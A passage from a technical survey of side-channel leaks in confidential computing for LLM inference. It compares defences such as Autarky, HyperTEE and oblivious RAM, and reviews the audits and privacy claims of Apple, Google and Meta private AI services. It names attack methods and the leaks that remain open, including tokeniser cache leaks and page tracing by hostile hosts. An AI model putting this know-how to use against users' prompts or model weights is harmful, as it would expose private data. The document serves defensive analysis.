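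Oblivious RAM would keep changing where the weights are stored, but the extra reading may outweigh the benefit here. With about 11,000 neurons per layer, as in Llama 2, a tree might have 13 levels with 4 lists of weights at each, so the server would read 52 lists to get one. If more than about 2% of the neurons are active, the server would read more than if it used all the weights. Of the ReLU-type models that Jo and colleagues profiled, only the sparsest falls below that level. The operator could also still infer how many neurons were active from the number of lookups.

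### Taking page faults away from the host

Software that nobody will rewrite needs a defence that limits what the host can observe. T-SGX, which hides an enclave's page faults from the operating system, makes programs take 1.5 times as long on average, according to *Autarky* (Orenbach, Baumann and Silberstein, 2020). Developers have to recompile their programs to use it, and the host can still read the accessed and dirty bits.

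Intel's AEX-Notify defends against single-stepping. After each interruption, the processor runs a handler inside the enclave that accesses the pages the next instruction needs. The address translation is then ready, so the instruction finishes before the timer can interrupt it. Intel has built this feature into its processors, but it does not hide page accesses, and Dutly and colleagues found ways to bypass it.

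Autarky would close the page channel in SGX itself. When an enclave caused a page fault, the processor would always report the same address, so the operating system could tell only that a fault had occurred. It could not resume the enclave until a handler inside the enclave had examined the fault. The processor would also treat a cleared accessed or dirty bit as a fault, so the host could not read the bits unnoticed. If a page that should be in memory were missing, the handler could treat the fault as an attack and shut the enclave down.

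Orenbach and colleagues estimate that the extra hardware checks would slow programs by 0.07%, assuming ten more processor cycles for each new address translation. Their prototype ran on ordinary processors without these checks, so it measured the software's overhead but did not stop the attack.

An enclave that doesn't fit in its protected memory still has to move pages in and out, and the host sees which pages move. Autarky offers several ways to limit this leak:

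- The enclave can load pages in groups. With groups of ten pages and items of 256 bytes, the host has a 0.6% chance of guessing which item the program wanted, provided all items are equally likely.
- It can shut down when faults become too frequent. This slowed 14 test programs by 6% on average and required no changes to them, but some page accesses still leak.
- It can use oblivious RAM with a cache of recently used data. The host could no longer observe the cache, which would make oblivious RAM far faster. Without such a cache, the team's test was 232 times slower.

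When Hunspell's dictionary fitted in memory, the protection did not slow it down. With 15 dictionaries, which did not all fit in memory, Hunspell ran 25% slower, mostly because it had to load them. A model server that keeps all its weights in memory would be closer to the first case, since it could treat every fault as an attack. The host could still remove a page and see whether the enclave shuts down, but it would learn very little from each restart, and the enclave's owner could notice the restarts.

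*HyperTEE*, by Bai, Li and colleagues, moves memory management out of the host's reach, onto a separate processor core with its own memory. Each enclave gets a private page table, and the separate core picks extra pages at random when it moves memory to disk, so the host can't tell which ones matter. On a prototype built from programmable chips, enclaves ran 2.0% slower and other programs 1.9% slower, and the additions would take up less than 1% of a processor's area. Bai and colleagues describe the design mainly for enclaves but say it also suits confidential VMs. Cache attacks on the protected program remain possible, as with Autarky.

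### Fixed mappings and separate cache lines

On Intel TDX, the fixed page mappings that Hornetz and colleagues propose would prevent the host from blocking the pages that hold the tokeniser's vocabulary. The host could then no longer trace accesses to those pages or use them to time its cache probes exactly. It could also no longer move the pages, but many guests never need that.

Their proposal would let the guest's and the host's copies of a cache line coexist by changing the tag that the processor uses to find cached data. The processor derives this tag from the physical address, and would have to add the encryption key's number to it. This would stop Load+Probe and TSX-Probe, but it would not stop Prime+Probe, because the host and the guest would still compete for the same cache space.

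Neither proposal exists in hardware, and the team did not measure the cost of either. Shipped processors already give confidential VMs some protection through ciphertext hiding and TDX's defence against single-stepping, but neither feature stops the host from recording page accesses.

### Can a guest notice that someone is watching?

Crude attacks are easy to notice because they cause far more page faults than normal operation. One by Xu and colleagues made opening a photograph 200 times slower. Orenbach and colleagues cite a defence called Varys, which limits how often an enclave may be interrupted and slows programs by 15%. The limit has to allow for ordinary interruptions, because software inside an enclave cannot distinguish a malicious fault from one caused by the operating system running short of memory.

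In a confidential VM, the hypervisor handles nested page table faults, so the guest has to infer them from their side effects. Hornetz and colleagues suggest a monitor inside the guest that reads the guest's performance counters and raises an alarm when they differ from a normal run. They expect this to work for some programs but did not test it. MWAIT-Probe would be harder to catch because it causes no page faults.

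The SparSEEty attack slows the server by only 3.7% to 7.2%, because it monitors a hundred neurons instead of all of them. A slowdown of this size may look ordinary, since a model server's speed also varies with the length of the conversation and the number of users. For example, if replies of a certain length take 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second, a 5% slowdown adds half a second to a typical reply, which is within the normal variation.

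Averaging reply times helps detect an attack that continues over many requests. The average of 36 such replies has a standard deviation of about 0.17 seconds (1/√36), so a shift of 0.5 seconds would stand out. But an operator who wants one particular prompt can attack that request alone, which moves the average by 0.014 seconds. The operator also runs the machine on which the developer measures normal speed, and could keep it slightly slow from the start.

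Even a correct alarm may come too late. Stopping the server can protect a key that takes thousands of runs to extract, but TDXRay can read a prompt from a single observation.

| Defence | What it closes | What it leaves open | Measured cost | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scan of the embedding table | Page and cache leaks from the lookup | Ciphertext, if the code writes partial results | 2.9 times the prompt processing time | Research code for existing processors |
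| Circuit ORAM for the embedding table | Page and cache leaks from the lookup | Number of lookups | 37% more prompt processing time | Research code for existing processors |
| Deep hash embedding | Page and cache leaks from the lookup | Number of tokens | 3.4% more prompt processing time; slightly worse predictions | Research code; the model needs retraining |
| Oblivious tokeniser | Which vocabulary entry the program uses | Number of lookups | 52 to 369 times per lookup, or microseconds per token | Research prototype |
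| Deterministic multiplexing | Page faults | Cache and timing | 705 times on average; at most 29% after optimisation | Research compiler for cryptographic code |
| Using all neurons | Which neurons are active | Leaks from other steps | Loss of a speed-up of up to 2 times | Possible today |
| Shuffled neuron placement | Locating neurons from the model file | Profiling with chosen prompts | Not measured | Proposal |
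| T-SGX | Page faults | Accessed and dirty bits, caches | 1.5 times the running time | Research software for some Intel processors |
| AEX-Notify | Precise single-stepping of enclaves | Page accesses, coarse instruction counts | Extra work after each interruption | Shipped Intel processors |
| Autarky | Page faults, accessed and dirty bits | Caches, some legitimate page moves | 0.07% estimated for the hardware; 6% with limited paging | Proposal; needs new hardware |
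| HyperTEE | Host control of page tables | Caches | 2.0% for enclaves | Research prototype |
| Fixed page mappings in TDX | Page trace for the chosen pages | Caches | Not measured | Proposal |
| Cache tags with the key number | Load+Probe, TSX-Probe | Page trace, Prime+Probe | Not measured | Proposal; needs new hardware |
| Anomaly detection | Nothing directly; exposes heavy monitoring | Brief or light attacks | Not measured for confidential VMs | Proposal |

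## What do private AI services promise against their own operators?

Apple, Google and Meta promise users of their private AI services that nobody else, including company staff, can read what they send. There is little evidence on side channels in these services. The auditors of Meta's service noticed a probable leak in the tokeniser but did not try to exploit it, and the audit of Google's service did not cover the AMD platform, where page-fault and cache leaks would occur.

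### Two ways to keep the operator out

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' devices, and Meta wants to keep them hidden from itself even when a model on its servers needs the text. The white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes confidential VMs on AMD SEV-SNP processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The user's phone checks the attestation report. It also requires proof that the VM's software appears in a public log run by Cloudflare, an outside company, so Meta cannot secretly switch to a different program.

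This design treats the host as hostile, whereas Apple tries to leave its staff no way to interfere with a running server. *Private Cloud Compute* allows no interface that would let engineers bypass the protections, even during a serious outage, and no way to load additional software at runtime. An operator needs a modified hypervisor or operating system to trace page faults, so this rule would prevent such an attack. The protection then depends heavily on Apple's software having no flaw that lets someone in.

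Google uses both approaches. According to *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the servers that receive and prepare requests are confidential VMs on AMD processors. The models run on TPUs, Google's AI chips, on a "hardened" platform where nobody can open a command line. Google says the result is comparable to a typical TEE.

Attestation currently requires more trust in Google than in Meta, because Google itself does an important part of the checking. Its internal service compares each server's measurements with internal reference values and then gives the server a secret key. The user's device accepts servers that can prove they hold such a key. Google publishes hashes of the server programs and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

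Microsoft's Azure instead rents machines to other companies. Hornetz and colleagues describe its confidential VMs and GPUs, which customers can use through Azure Machine Learning to serve their own models.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the hardware | Apple | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
| Secrets to be kept from the operator | Users' requests | Users' requests | Users' messages | Customers' data and models |
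| Processors | Apple's own chips | AMD SEV-SNP and Google TPUs | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | Confidential VMs and GPUs such as the H100 |
| Side channels | Rewards for flaws involving internal access | Not mentioned in the 2025 brief | Acknowledged, with AMD's exclusion | Outside the processor makers' threat models |
| Physical access | In scope, including the supply chain | In scope | In scope, with acknowledged gaps | Largely outside the processor makers' threat models |
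| Main countermeasures | No privileged access at runtime; no targeting of chosen users | No command line on TPU servers; memory encryption; anonymous routing | Public software log; anonymous routing; host monitoring | Memory encryption and attestation |

### Does anonymity help against a side channel?

Apple, Google and Meta all want to prevent an attacker from singling out one user, a property they call *non-targetability*. In Meta's version, the phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that it runs a genuine WhatsApp client without identifying the user. It then connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the phone's IP address. Meta therefore assigns the request to a machine without knowing who sent it.

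If a rogue technician attaches an interposer to one of 1,000 machines, the technician cannot steer a chosen person's request to that machine and sees only about one request in a thousand, from unknown people. This is a real obstacle for an attacker who has to tamper with each machine by hand.

This obstacle is much smaller for someone who controls the host software on all 1,000 machines, because page tracing needs no equipment and could run on every one of them. The attacker would still not know from the network who wrote a message, but private conversations often contain names that could identify the writer.

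Meta's latest white paper also describes features whose traffic goes directly to the chosen machine after the anonymous selection, which can reveal the user's internet address to Meta. Random selection, strict limits on retries and a minimum number of candidate machines still prevent Meta from choosing which machine the user gets, but an operator who can trace any machine does not need to make that choice.

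### Which leaks does Meta address?

Meta acknowledges that AMD excludes side channels such as Prime+Probe. It says that "compensating controls" can address them, as can suitably written software in some cases. Several of its controls do remove specific leaks:

- The server discards the KV cache after each request. One customer should therefore be unable to discover another's prompt by timing responses from a shared cache.
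- The system hides the amount of traffic to models that classify messages, because the size could reveal the result.
- The VM reports processor and memory use only for the whole system, at intervals that Meta considers safe, and limits how often staff can request detailed diagnostics.

The last measure limits what an employee could learn from Meta's monitoring tools. It does not restrict the hypervisor, which can take its own measurements at any frequency. None of the three measures hides the tokeniser's memory accesses.

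Some text also leaves the TEE by design. If a prompt needs current information, the model can write a web search query, which goes in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search company. Meta allows up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, so up to 500 characters based on a private conversation can reach the operator without an attack. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries. Users can see the queries and turn web search off.

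### What the auditors tested

Six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Private Processing in February 2025, before its launch, and later checked Meta's repairs. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, list 28 findings, eight of them of high severity. Meta resolved 16 fully and four partly, and left eight unresolved. These findings bear most directly on what a hostile host could learn:

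| Finding | Severity | Status after the review |
|---|---|---|
| The VM did not check the GPU's attestation | High | Resolved |
| The hypervisor could inject code through hardware description tables | High | Resolved |
| The size of the model's output is visible | Low | Unresolved |
| The tokeniser may leak text through the cache | Informational | Unresolved |
| The VM's defences against Spectre attacks were off | Informational | Resolved |
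| Cryptographic libraries had known timing flaws | Informational | Partly resolved |
| The phone did not require all of AMD's optional protections | Informational | Partly resolved |

The missing GPU check shows why an audit is useful even when the hardware works as intended. Meta had switched on the H100's confidential mode, but the VM did not verify that it was connected to a real H100. An insider could have connected a fake one that recorded the data and passed it to an unprotected GPU.

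The tokeniser finding concerns tiktoken, which Private Processing used at the time. Tiktoken splits the text using a pattern matcher, whose memory accesses may depend on the characters, then looks up each piece in a hash table, much as llama.cpp does. The hash function has no secret key, so an attacker can compute which bucket each piece belongs to. Hess and colleagues point out that an AMD host could observe these accesses with SEV-Step, though this might slow the system noticeably. They ran no cache attacks and recommended further study.

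They rated the leak informational, their lowest level, which means it poses no immediate risk. That rating now looks too low, because Hornetz and colleagues have since recovered prompts from a similar lookup on Intel TDX, where the host has fewer powers than on AMD's processors. But their experiment used a different tokeniser and processor, so it doesn't establish how much text an operator could recover from Private Processing.

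Meta replied that it would follow the research and continue to harden its systems. It has stopped its processors from running two threads on each core, and the phone checks this setting. This prevents a spy program from sharing a core with the VM, but the host can still cause page faults or single-step the VM without a second thread.

Hess and colleagues suggested two stronger remedies. First, the tokeniser could rearrange its hash table at random for every message, so that an operator could no longer learn the arrangement by sending prompts. The pattern matcher would still need separate protection. Second, the phone could do the tokenising instead and send only token numbers.

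Processors start some instructions before it is clear whether they are needed, then discard the unneeded ones. Spectre attacks exploit the traces that discarded instructions leave in the cache, so even constant-time code can leak. Meta switched on the VM's Linux kernel defences against Spectre, which had been off. It kept a version of OpenSSL with a known timing flaw because the newest version was much slower and Meta knew of no practical attack. The auditors agreed that the flaw did not directly affect the functions the service used.

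Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. That is more favourable than the audit's own list, in which two of the eight high-severity findings are only partly resolved. The claim also does not account for the tokeniser leak, unless a leak that nobody has exploited does not count as compromising the privacy model.

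NCC Group, another security firm, audited Private Processing separately. The audit took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*, and produced 21 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's service, including its architecture, encrypted channels, front-end server and TPU platform. The review excluded the confidential computing platform based on AMD SEV-SNP. Google's statement that an external auditor validated its system design is therefore little evidence of what a hostile host could learn from the AMD machines.

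Apple relies more on open inspection. In *PCC* (2024), Trail of Bits praised the design's conventional security, but it based its assessment only on Apple's announcement, before any code was available. Apple has since published some of the source code. It also offers rewards, described in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, for flaws in several categories, including attacks by someone with physical or internal access. The rewards give researchers a reason to look for side channels, but they don't show whether the system leaks data through them.

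### Who guards the machines?

Apple wants non-targetability to hold even against highly sophisticated attackers who tamper with servers in the supply chain. In an audit report on the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute, Apple (2026) names three outside data-centre companies that provide physical security at some sites: Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC. The report covers management controls from May 2025 to April 2026, not leakage through processor caches.

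Apple and Google are working to extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's platform, according to *Verifiable, private AI*, thenote.app's summary of a Google Cloud announcement. Google would then operate the machines running it, and Apple would be a tenant.

Meta says it encrypts the VM's memory so that nobody can inspect the memory chips. The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks showed that encryption alone is not enough against an interposer. To protect the H100's unencrypted memory and GPU links, Meta relies partly on how hard such fast connections are to tap and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them.

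Physical attacks illustrate the gap between a goal and a test particularly well. The threat model in the audit includes Meta engineers with lasting physical access to the servers, but Hess and colleagues did not attempt any physical tampering or analyse physical side channels. They offered recommendations instead:

- Use AMD processors of the Zen 4 generation or later, because researchers had published cheap voltage attacks on Zen 2 and Zen 3.
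- Lock the servers in enclosures with numbered seals, and cut the power if someone opens one, so that the machine loses the keys that identify it.
- Give each approved processor a certificate that the user's phone can check.

The first recommendation addresses voltage attacks, not ciphertext leaks. A Zen 4 machine would satisfy it, but AMD lists ciphertext hiding as a Zen 5 feature.

Meta has partly adopted the third. It records each processor's identity when the machine first joins the service, watches for unexpected changes, and publishes a hash of the processor's attestation certificate in Cloudflare's log. Outsiders can therefore check whether the log includes a processor known to be compromised, but not whether a listed processor is still in Meta's data centre with nothing attached to it. A correct certificate also does not guarantee that the connection ends at the right machine. SC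 Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the relay flaw disclosed in July 2026 affected Private Processing.

### Protecting weights in an owned or a rented data centre

The TEE in Private Processing protects users by limiting what Meta can do. It does not hide the model from Meta, which keeps the weights private but publishes a hash of them so that it cannot swap models unnoticed. A developer that wants to protect its weights in its own data centre must instead defend against an employee or intruder who has gained control of some hosts.

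Such a developer can keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside attested VMs. Each VM needs a small trusted program, a *loader*, that controls what else can run there. Meta's loader, for example, starts a software package only after checking its hash against an approved list and checking its entry in the public log. A similar loader could ensure that only approved software handles the weights.

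Hornetz and colleagues report that Anthropic has developed trusted loaders for confidential inference in virtual machines and that OpenAI has proposed trusted hardware platforms for advanced AI. OpenAI's proposal describes a goal. Even a finished loader controls only which programs run, so it does not change what a host can learn from page faults while an approved program is running.

Side channels are less of a problem for weights than for prompts, because page and cache traces reveal little about the numbers in a dense model. An insider who wanted the weights would do better to get a malicious program approved. The VM running it would pass attestation, receive the key and send out the weights, even if the hardware had no flaws. Meta addresses the equivalent threat to messages by requiring several people to review changes and restricting access to the systems that build the software.

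The owner of a data centre can also protect against much of what AMD and Intel exclude from their security guarantees. It can guard the building, choose newer processors, install patches as soon as it receives them and record every change to the host software. For example, Meta's host monitoring logs new kernel modules and activity by attached devices, which could expose an employee who installs a tracing tool. These measures work because the company and the rogue employee have opposing interests.

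A developer that rents machines, for example on Azure, cannot do most of this. The cloud provider guards the building, installs the patches and keeps the logs, but it is also the party the TEE is supposed to keep out. Attestation cannot rule out an interposer, so the developer has to rely on contracts and the provider's reputation for that risk.

An owner that discovers a compromised host can disconnect the machine and search the building for whoever was responsible, while a tenant can only stop sending keys.
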